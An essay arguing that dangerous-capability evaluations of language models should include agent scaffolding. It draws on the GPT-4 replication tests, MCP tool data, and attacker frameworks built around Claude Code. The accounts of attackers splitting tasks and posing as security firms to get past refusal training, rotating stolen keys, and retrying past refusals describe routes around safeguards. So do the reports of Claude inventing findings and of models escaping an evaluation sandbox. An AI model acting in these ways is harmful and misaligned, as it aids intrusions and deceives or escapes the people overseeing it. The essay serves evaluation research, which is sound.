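# Why dangerous-capability evaluations of deployed language models should include scaffolding

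## What is a scaffold, and what is the argument for testing with one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function, y = LM(c), where y is the output and c is the context (everything the model receives, which may include images or video). By itself the model cannot open a file, run a program or look at a web page. It also keeps no record of earlier exchanges, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the bare model a "stateless text-completion engine". When a chat product seems to remember yesterday's conversation, ordinary software has fetched the old text and added it to the context.

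That surrounding software is the scaffold, which many engineers also call a "harness". It feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools the model calls, stores notes and determines when to call the model again. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, report that some writers use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that then executes it. The paper drops this distinction because, in practice, the running program keeps rebuilding what the engineers assembled. A model and its scaffold, acting in several steps towards a goal, are together called an agent; *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". For example, the documentation for the coding product Claude Code, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and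 Claude as the model inside it.

The core of an agent's scaffold is a loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a version in which the scaffold first sets up the instructions and tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, calls the model and inspects the output. If the output is a final answer, the run ends. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the conversation and starts another round. Before each new round, the scaffold compresses the conversation if it has exceeded a set length, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

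Builders add a good deal to this loop. The scaffold may run the same task several times and keep the best result, or call other models. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* gives the example of one model that proposes ideas and another that criticises them. Gertler and colleagues list eight components and illustrate them with an agent that does research through a web browser. The agent plans its searches, keeps its source list and findings throughout the session, follows standing instructions to prefer primary sources, checks that the cited pages support its claims and retries failed page requests. Two of the components, the sandbox and the permission rules, restrict the agent. It can reach only certain sites and needs the user's approval before it signs in anywhere or submits a form. A scaffold can therefore lower what a model achieves as well as raise it.

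### One errand, with and without a scaffold

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) explains its scaffold using a harmless example task, summarising the file info.txt. Suppose a user gives this request to a model without a scaffold, as a single prompt. The file's contents are not in the context, so the best the model can do is ask the user to paste them in. A worse response would be to invent a summary. If the user pastes the contents in, the model will probably summarise them well, but a person will have done part of the task by fetching them.

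Now put the same model in a scaffold with one tool, a command line, and suppose that the file sits in a subfolder.

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the tool and the format for requesting it.
2. The model returns a command to print info.txt, and the scaffold runs it.
3. The computer returns an error: no such file. The scaffold adds the error message to the context and calls the model again.
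4. The model, with the error now in its input, returns a command that lists every file in the subfolders. The scaffold runs this too and adds the listing.
5. The model returns a corrected command with the right folder in it, and the contents of the file enter the context.
6. The model returns a summary and a signal that it has finished. The scaffold stops.

The function y = LM(c) ran four times with the same model, and only c changed. Pan and colleagues treat a single prompt as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call the model only once and take no outside action. "Testing with a scaffold" can therefore mean using anything from the twenty or so lines of code this errand needs to a system that a team has tuned for months.

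Models read and write text in word pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. A token budget is the number of tokens an agent may read and write before a test stops it.

Scaffolding differs from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's internal parameters. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, classes both as "post-training enhancements" but distinguishes methods that modify the parameters from methods that change how people use the model. AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding*, an introductory article that also argues for testing with scaffolds, makes the same distinction. Anyone who can send text to a model and write a short program can build a scaffold, whereas fine-tuning requires access to the parameters or to a training service that the developer chooses to offer. The boundary has blurred somewhat because, as Gertler and colleagues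 point out, developers now train models within particular harnesses.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm or help someone do it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes hacking, help with acquiring weapons, building new AI systems and "self-proliferation", in which a model spreads copies of itself beyond its developer's control. They want the results to inform decisions about whether to start or continue a training run, whether and how to release the model, what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to guard the model against theft and misuse.

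CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources the actor already has, and then measure which bottleneck the model removes. A description of who might cause harm and by what route is called a threat model. A high score on a hard task does not show who could cause harm with the model or which bottleneck it removes. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges, and its answer is more useful to a state laboratory than to a novice.

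A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Developers increasingly defend a release with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a common premise of these cases: if a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with it. That inference is only as reliable as the test's elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, whether by prompting, scaffolding, larger budgets or further training. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this work, so that the score falls below what others could get. The elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the score that more elicitation would produce.

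The gap can go unnoticed for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking such a model to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance. This improvement didn't require training a new model. As early as May 2023, they wanted evaluations to study models both with and without external tools.

Evaluators often report an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

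### The first agent tests, in 2023

Evaluators were testing models with scaffolds before most of these terms were in use. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became the independent testing organisation METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. ARC found the model ineffective at these tasks.

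OpenAI cautioned that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and had not seen the final version, which could handle longer contexts and solved some problems better. It wrote that ARC would need to repeat the work on the final version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the released model reliably. In a separate test, a chemist on the red team (people whom a developer recruits to attack its own model) gave GPT-4 tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules and checking whether a compound was on sale. With these tools, GPT-4 found purchasable alternatives to a benign leukaemia drug.

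Kinniment and colleagues published the fuller study later that year. They built four agents and tested them on 12 tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest of these. The researchers wrote that their results did not put an upper bound on the risk, and that an assessment ought to consider the most powerful agents someone could build from a model. In its own summary, the team, then called ARC Evals, added that its agents probably did not capture the models' full abilities, though it also thought casual users were unlikely to build dangerous agents.

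A similar test a year later shows that a failure alone reveals little about its cause. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a 0% success rate across 100 trials on replication tasks, with "relevant tooling" supplied. The model completed substeps, such as creating access keys and logging into machines. A few runs passed the automatic grader, but people who read the transcripts found that the model had skipped the real task. A score like this is consistent with a model that lacks the ability or one that needs only an added checking step to succeed. Outside testing of this sort has since become a regular part of some releases. For example, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

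### The argument

AISafety.info makes its case in two sentences. Laid out step by step, it runs as follows.

Premise 1: Once a developer has released a model, users will build scaffolds around it to make it more powerful.

Premise 2: The danger of a release depends on what the model can do in those users' hands.

Premise 3: Prompts alone do not reveal what that is.

Conclusion: Evaluators should put dedicated effort into pushing the model to its limits, scaffolding included, before release.

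The wording of the second premise is a reconstruction. The article refers to the model's "latent capabilities" and treats these as what matters for danger. Latent capability is the same as capability in users' hands only if some user finds a scaffold close to the best possible one. The argument depends on this extra assumption, which may well hold for a popular model after a few years of tinkering.

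The conclusion should therefore be split into a modest one and a strong one. The modest conclusion is that a test without any scaffold is inadequate. This follows almost directly from the three premises, because if people will run the model in a loop with tools, a test that never does so measures something other than the model as people will use it. The strong conclusion is that the test should find the best performance that any scaffold could draw from the model. The premises are not enough to support this. One would also have to show that somebody dangerous will get near that limit, and that evaluators can tell when they have reached it.

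The AISafety.info article makes two remarks that fit poorly with the strong conclusion. It says that a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications, and that nobody knows what the limits of scaffolding are. If the first remark also holds for dangerous tasks, a competent simple scaffold already shows an evaluator most of what a model can do with scaffolding, and if the second holds, no evaluator can certify that its scaffold is the best possible. Evaluators seem to recognize the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has sought outside help, and *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding* (Wang, Arbeid and colleagues) offered payment for agent scaffolds that would help the institute assess dangerous capabilities. Many positions lie between the two conclusions, such as a rule that the test should match what an attacker of stated skill and budget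 could build. METR's guidelines on elicitation and the rules of companies and governments are attempts to settle on one.

Each premise can be tested against evidence. The claim that users will build scaffolds would weaken if nearly everyone used the developer's scaffold, or if developers could block other scaffolds. An evaluator could then just test the product. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks by third parties among the reasons to retest a model after deployment, so it does not assume that either condition holds. In any case, evaluators could learn little about a determined attacker from figures on ordinary customers, because an attacker needs only one scaffold that works.

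The claim that danger depends on what users can do with the model would be weaker if other factors mattered more, such as laboratory materials or safeguards that withstand scaffolded use. The claim may also be too narrow. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during an internal hacking evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. No customer was involved, so the incident undercuts the assumption that the danger begins at release, but it doesn't weaken the case for scaffolded testing.

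Premise 3, on prompts, is the easiest to check with numbers, because an evaluator can run one model under several scaffolds and compare the results. The premise would weaken if elaborate scaffolds stopped beating plain ones, which is a real possibility now that developers train models to work in a loop. That finding would count mainly against the strong conclusion. It would have little bearing on the modest conclusion, because a model without a loop still cannot run a command or see the error it returns.

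## Will people build scaffolds around a released model?

The record since 2023 suggests that people will build scaffolds around a popular model once it is released. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and sixteen days later the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an open-source scaffold. A user typed in a goal, and the scaffold had the model split it into subtasks and work through them with web browsing and file tools. People soon tried it on software development, market research and writing. One user set up a version named ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but the attempt failed.

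Developers later began to ship scaffolds of their own. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025. On 7 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had 3 million weekly users, according to KultureGeek's *Codex franchit les 3 millions d’utilisateurs* (2026). By August the figure was 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), which cites the head of Codex and internal data obtained by CNBC. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI's summer milestones combined Codex with a related product, ChatGPT Work. Huxiu also puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and over $14 billion in June. In India, more than a quarter of Codex requests are for work other than programming, such as drafting documents, according to company data in The New Indian Express' *OpenAI Codex usage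 in India surges 27-fold since start of 2026* (2026).

These figures cover people who run a model inside an agent, but the developer supplies the scaffold. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for AISI of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), provides better evidence on what users add. MCP is an open standard for connecting tools to agents. Anyone can write an MCP server, a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, and publish it for others to install.

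Stein collected 177,436 public tools from 19,388 such servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. About 4,900 tools existed at the start of 2025. Downloads grew from 0.08 million to 14 million a month over roughly the same period. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, while the share of tools that only read or analyse data fell. Companies that the main server lists mark as official publishers supplied only about 5% of the tools, but their servers accounted for more than half of all downloads. Outsiders sometimes build tools well before the developers do. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic, which makes Claude, built a calendar tool into its chat product and eight months before OpenAI did.

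The study could overstate or understate how much people use tools with agents. Downloads count installations, so they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download counts. The data may mostly record what programmers are trying out, since servers for software and IT work account for 90% of downloads. A survey cited in the study also found that 68% of those deploying agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. But the count leaves out all private tools, and a serious attacker would have little reason to publish theirs.

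OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users instruct through messaging apps, shows how fast a complete scaffold can now spread. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, built the first prototype in one hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). The first entry in the project's public code history dates from 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026, 600 people had contributed to the project and 196,000 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking it (Willison, 2026). Many of those users will never have run the program, but the 600 contributors did a lot of engineering in under three months, and no evaluator could have included that work in a test in early November.

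### What attackers have built

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. After a human operator entered a target, the framework used Claude to break the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and passed each job to a separate Claude agent. Ordinary software stored the state of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from sessions that ran over several days. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source programs for security testing, connected through MCP.

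Splitting up the work this way also helped the attackers get past Claude's refusal training, because each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's main technical problem was that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

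When the account appeared, some outside security researchers doubted that the model had worked with so little supervision, and some complained that Anthropic had published nothing they could use to check the story. The complaint about evidence is fair, because the report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that could help other defenders recognise the same intruder. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own inference from request volumes and timing. It also measures effort rather than importance, since humans chose the targets and approved each escalation. But the first premise hardly depends on the percentage, because a group that did only half its work through Claude would still have built a scaffold around a released model. Claude Code was just one component of that scaffold, so a test of Claude Code as Anthropic ships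 it would have left out the layer that ran the campaign.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, states that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that provide much of the same scaffolding. In one case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Their setup included a lead agent that divided work among many others and a memory that kept targets and instructions between sessions. Its research into software flaws continued while they were away, and one of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In another case, a single French-speaking hacktivist directed a set of agents against European political parties, media and think tanks.

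Some of these attackers had also addressed the problem of invented findings, which had troubled GTG-1002. The student group instructed its agents to supply evidence for each suspected flaw, the hacktivist's framework vetted findings from different AI models, and a Russian-speaking criminal's workflow re-tested each claimed break-in before adding it to a report. These are all changes to the scaffold. An evaluator who had seen a model fail in 2025 because it invented findings, and concluded that it was too unreliable for this work, would have been assuming that attackers would not add a checking step.

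Anthropic cautions that it chose the most notable cases, which are not typical misuse. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how common such frameworks are, but they do show that attackers with very different resources have built them.

### How cheap scaffolds have become

This is partly because models now write much of the code. Stein looked for traces of AI coding agents in the public history of each MCP server and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The method detects only labelled traces, so the true share is probably higher.

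Researchers have gone further and had a model do all the design work. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a 2024 project by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, one model writes new agents in code, tests them and uses an archive of earlier attempts to write better ones. The resulting agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test and by 14.4 percentage points on a mathematics test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from a group that included the same three researchers, lets a coding agent edit its own scaffold. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system keeps the working versions as starting points for further edits. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% with no change to the underlying model.

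The gain on SWE-bench is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent was deliberately plain and human engineers had already made some of the same improvements. The method also needs a test that a computer can score repeatedly. This is a real obstacle in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, but a much smaller one in hacking, where a program can often check at once whether an attack has worked. Anthropic describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. Those agents were improving their tools rather than their own scaffold, but they used the same loop of editing, testing and keeping what works.

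Running costs vary more than building costs. AISI gave models a simulated corporate network to attack and let each run use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, such a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than the others, but at about a dollar a run, a hobbyist could afford to try many scaffolds with it.

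### Forms of access

Whether scaffolding is inevitable depends on how the developer releases the model. The claim is strongest for open weights, where the developer publishes the model's internal parameters for anyone to download. Users can build any scaffold, fine-tune the model and run everything on a private machine. The developer cannot monitor that machine, ban its owner or withdraw the copy. The downloaded model retains its refusal training, but AISI notes that people with access to the parameters can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without reversing the training, by repeating the attempt a few times.

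An application programming interface (API) lets a user's program send text to a model on the developer's computers and receive the reply. The user has almost complete freedom over the scaffold, because the loop, the tools and the memory all run on the user's side. The developer sees only the requests. It can limit their rate, scan them with classifiers (programs that flag harmful content) and ban accounts. But it would struggle to forbid powerful scaffolding itself, because the request pattern of an attack framework may look much like that of a busy software company. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity and banned accounts over the following ten days as it found them, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded.

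Bans also rely on an account belonging to the person using it. Programs access an API with a key, a secret code that works like a password, and criminals now steal and resell these keys. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month and rotated among them, so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

Releasing a model only through a chat window restricts users more. They can't replace the developer's software, but they can do the scaffold's job by hand, copying each command out of the chat, running it and pasting the result back in. This is tedious for a short task and impractical for one with thousands of steps. Browser-automation tools, which are among the most popular MCP tools, could in principle do the copying. The developer can watch for inhumanly fast typing and cap the number of messages, though a cap restricts long agent runs more than ordinary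 conversations.

One finding suggests that the form of access matters less than this reasoning implies. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Scores were statistically indistinguishable between users who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools. However, the sample contains only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and a user with a well-built scaffold and stolen keys is probably harder to catch. The finding is still evidence against assuming that a chat-only release is safe.

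Access for vetted users is the tightest of these arrangements. Anthropic blocks some hacking requests on its most capable models and, as Guru and colleagues explain, directs higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do through a verification programme for defenders. Vetted users may still build any scaffold they like, but the developer knows who they are. There is some evidence that tight control works, at least for a while. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which carry additional safeguards. The Russian-speaking criminal mentioned above attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, trying to reach a Claude model that was not yet public. Every attempt failed, though the criminal stole working API keys for other models from an AI vendor.

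Restrictions of this kind protect only for a time, because open models catch up. AISI found that the two leading open-weight models it tested matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI did not tune its scaffold for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. If they do, keeping a model behind an API or a vetting scheme will only delay when people can build freely around an equally capable one.

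### Misuse without an elaborate scaffold

Most recorded misuse does not resemble GTG-1002. Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 sought help with writing malware, which an ordinary conversation can provide. Only 54 used the model for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Guru and colleagues conclude that most of the banned users employ AI to prepare attacks, before any contact with a live target. Earlier cases are similar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. One could argue from this that evaluators should focus on simple requests and the safeguards meant to stop them.

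The argument has some force against the strong conclusion that testers must find the best scaffold anyone could build, but much less against the modest one. About 80% of the banned users misused Claude Code, so even unremarkable misuse usually took place inside a scaffold with tools and a loop, although the users had not built it. Testing with prompts alone would not have reproduced the conditions most of them worked in.

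Dangerous-capability evaluations also aren't meant to describe the average offender. The 54 accounts that used lateral movement had a mean risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, even though it used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way its framework chained those techniques together, and they expect scaffolding to become what separates the most dangerous users from the rest. That forecast relies heavily on one case. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

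## Why do prompts alone miss what a model can do?

Long after GPT-3's release, researchers got it to reason step by step by changing only the prompt, without a scaffold. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began their prompts with eight solved problems that spelled out the reasoning before the answer. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised the score of the largest GPT-3 model from 15.6% to 46.9% and that of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. A few months later Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised a GPT-3 model's score from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on another set of word problems.

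The technique works because what the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use each intermediate result in the next step instead of producing the answer all at once. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which takes extra computation but contains no reasoning. In the other, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as the ordinary prompt.

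A model's performance can depend heavily on who writes the prompt. Wei's team also tried to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If the first two had been running an evaluation, they would have reported that the models lacked the ability.

This history only partly supports the premise that prompts alone miss what a model can do. It shows that a careless test can miss most of an ability, but a better prompt was enough to reveal it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Developers have since built the technique into their models by training "reasoning models" to write out their working before they answer. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of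 Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 198 difficult science questions. Telling the older Gemini Flash 2.0 to think step by step, rather than to answer directly, improved its average score by 13.5%. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Gemini Flash 2.5 did slightly worse.

The case against relying on prompts therefore has to rest on help that no wording can provide, because it comes from outside the model.

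### Feedback and correction

A scaffold that runs the model's commands gives it information that did not exist when the user wrote the prompt, such as the error message from the first command in the info.txt task. This feedback lets the model fix mistakes that have visible effects, such as a wrong file path or a bug that crashes a program.

Small gains from correcting mistakes compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake makes the whole task fail. Without correction, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the agent notices 80% of its mistakes and retries each of those steps once, a step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.988^20, or about 79%.

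*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this kind of calculation to find how long a task can be for a given success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, the success rate falls to s after H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, a model with 95% accuracy per step can manage about 13 steps, and one with 98.8% accuracy can manage about 57. A gain of less than four percentage points per step therefore makes the feasible task more than four times as long.

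The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that a second try is as good as the first and that the agent can undo what it did wrong. It also assumes that the agent never mistakes a correct step for an error. Changing only the detection rate or the quality of the retry already makes a large difference:

| How the agent handles mistakes | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
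| No correction | 95.0% | 36% |
| Notices 80%; a retry works 95% of the time | 98.8% | 79% |
| Notices 40%; a retry works 95% of the time | 96.9% | 53% |
| Notices 80%; a retry works 50% of the time | 97.0% | 54% |
| Notices 80%; every retry repeats the mistake | 95.0% | 36% |

The last row describes a misunderstanding rather than a slip. An agent that is wrong about which server holds the data will probably go to the wrong server again. Some steps can't be retried, for example when a failed login locks the account.

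One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. They then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models needed no outside knowledge or plan. The strongest model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got the first turn right almost every time, but its chance of having made no errors fell below half within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did on the hundredth turn. Prompting a model to verify its own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. A log full of failed attempts can therefore hurt an older model's performance as well as help it.

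It is less clear how well agents recover from mistakes on realistic tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord found that METR's time-horizon results roughly fit a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis showed that the failure rate fell over the course of a task for every model. Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates success on tasks well beyond an agent's 50% time horizon and overestimates it on short ones. The decline may mean that agents do recover, but it could also arise because the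 tests mix easy and hard tasks, and an agent still on course after several hours is more likely to be working on an easy one.

A scaffold that only shows a model a result does not make the model use it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents working on simulated scientific problems. The agents had tools and ran in a loop, but in 68% of the runs examined, an agent obtained a piece of evidence and carried on without using it. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the labelling and the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are no longer the strongest available.

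### Tools, notes and smaller parts

Tools can do work that the model does unreliably. Wei and colleagues had a short program recompute every equation in the models' written reasoning. On one collection of simple word problems, this raised the score of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, from 57.9% to 69.3%. PaLM gained less than two points on GSM8K, presumably because few of its remaining mistakes were arithmetical. A calculator can't help when the model has set up the wrong equation. Similarly, a search tool can supply a fact that the model never learned, but the model still has to search for the right thing and recognise it. When a tool covers the whole weakness, though, the failure can disappear. A model that could run code would not need to keep the running total in Sinha's test. It could write a few lines to add up the numbers, and the length of the list would hardly matter.

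Notes help when a task produces more text than the model can take in at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the reasons for them, so it had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the software with these settings and recommends it in the article, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to check.

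Notes preserve false conclusions as well as true ones, and a summary may omit a detail that later matters. Discarding earlier context sometimes works better. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier turns made non-reasoning models less likely to repeat their errors. A scaffold's memory therefore has to suit the model, which is one reason an evaluator cannot assume that a scaffold tuned for last year's model will still get the best performance from this year's.

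Splitting a task into parts helps when the task is too much for one model call. When Sinha and colleagues named several words at once and asked for the total without written reasoning, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six. When they gave it one word per turn and kept only correct answers in the record, it was nearly perfect even on the hundredth turn. But if every part must succeed, the parts' chances of success multiply, and under Ord's constant-rate model six ten-minute jobs are exactly as risky as a single one-hour job. Splitting therefore helps only if it makes the parts easier or allows a check between them.

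Scaffolding also does little for a task whose main difficulty is working out what the evidence means as a whole. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs, which is a very generous form of scaffolding. One or two steps were enough to improve results when agents had to build a machine-learning model that predicts properties, but agents identifying a molecule from its spectra improved only if they received nearly the whole solution.

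### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Repetition reduces failures that come from bad luck, such as starting with an unpromising idea.

Repeated attempts do not help with a task that a model fails every time. If a model scores 5% on a set of tasks because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, its score will still be 5% after twenty attempts at each task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success within a limited amount of computation. The model practically never succeeds on tasks at one extreme and reliably succeeds on tasks at the other. Repeated attempts make a difference on the tasks in between. An average over single attempts does not show how many tasks are in that middle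 group.

The 64% figure also holds only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the experimenters had to pick a final answer without the solutions, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because both methods often missed correct answers that the model had produced.

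A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits how often an agent can succeed, however many attempts it gets. Suppose the agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts uses a checker that accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones. Then 5% of all attempts are correct and accepted, and 4.75% are wrong and accepted. If the agent stops at the first accepted result, that result is correct only about 51% of the time. With 20 attempts, the agent ends with a correct result in about 45% of cases, a wrong one in 42% and none in 13%.

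Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models wrote more programs that passed ordinary tests but were wrong, so some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. An evaluator who counts a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds is using the test's answer key as a perfect checker, which an attacker may not have.

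### Where checking is possible

Hacking attempts can be checked quickly, which makes it easier to improve scaffolds automatically for hacking than for biology. Quick checks also help an agent during the task itself. An agent that can test its own exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) can correct its mistakes and keep trying until its budget runs out. The check is less complete against a live target, because an intruder may not find out whether the defenders have noticed.

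When a laboratory protocol fails, the user may not know whether the instructions, the materials or their own technique was at fault. A scaffold can still search the literature, do calculations and keep notes, but it cannot test and correct the protocol by itself. A scaffold therefore probably adds more to a model's hacking score than to its practical help with biology.

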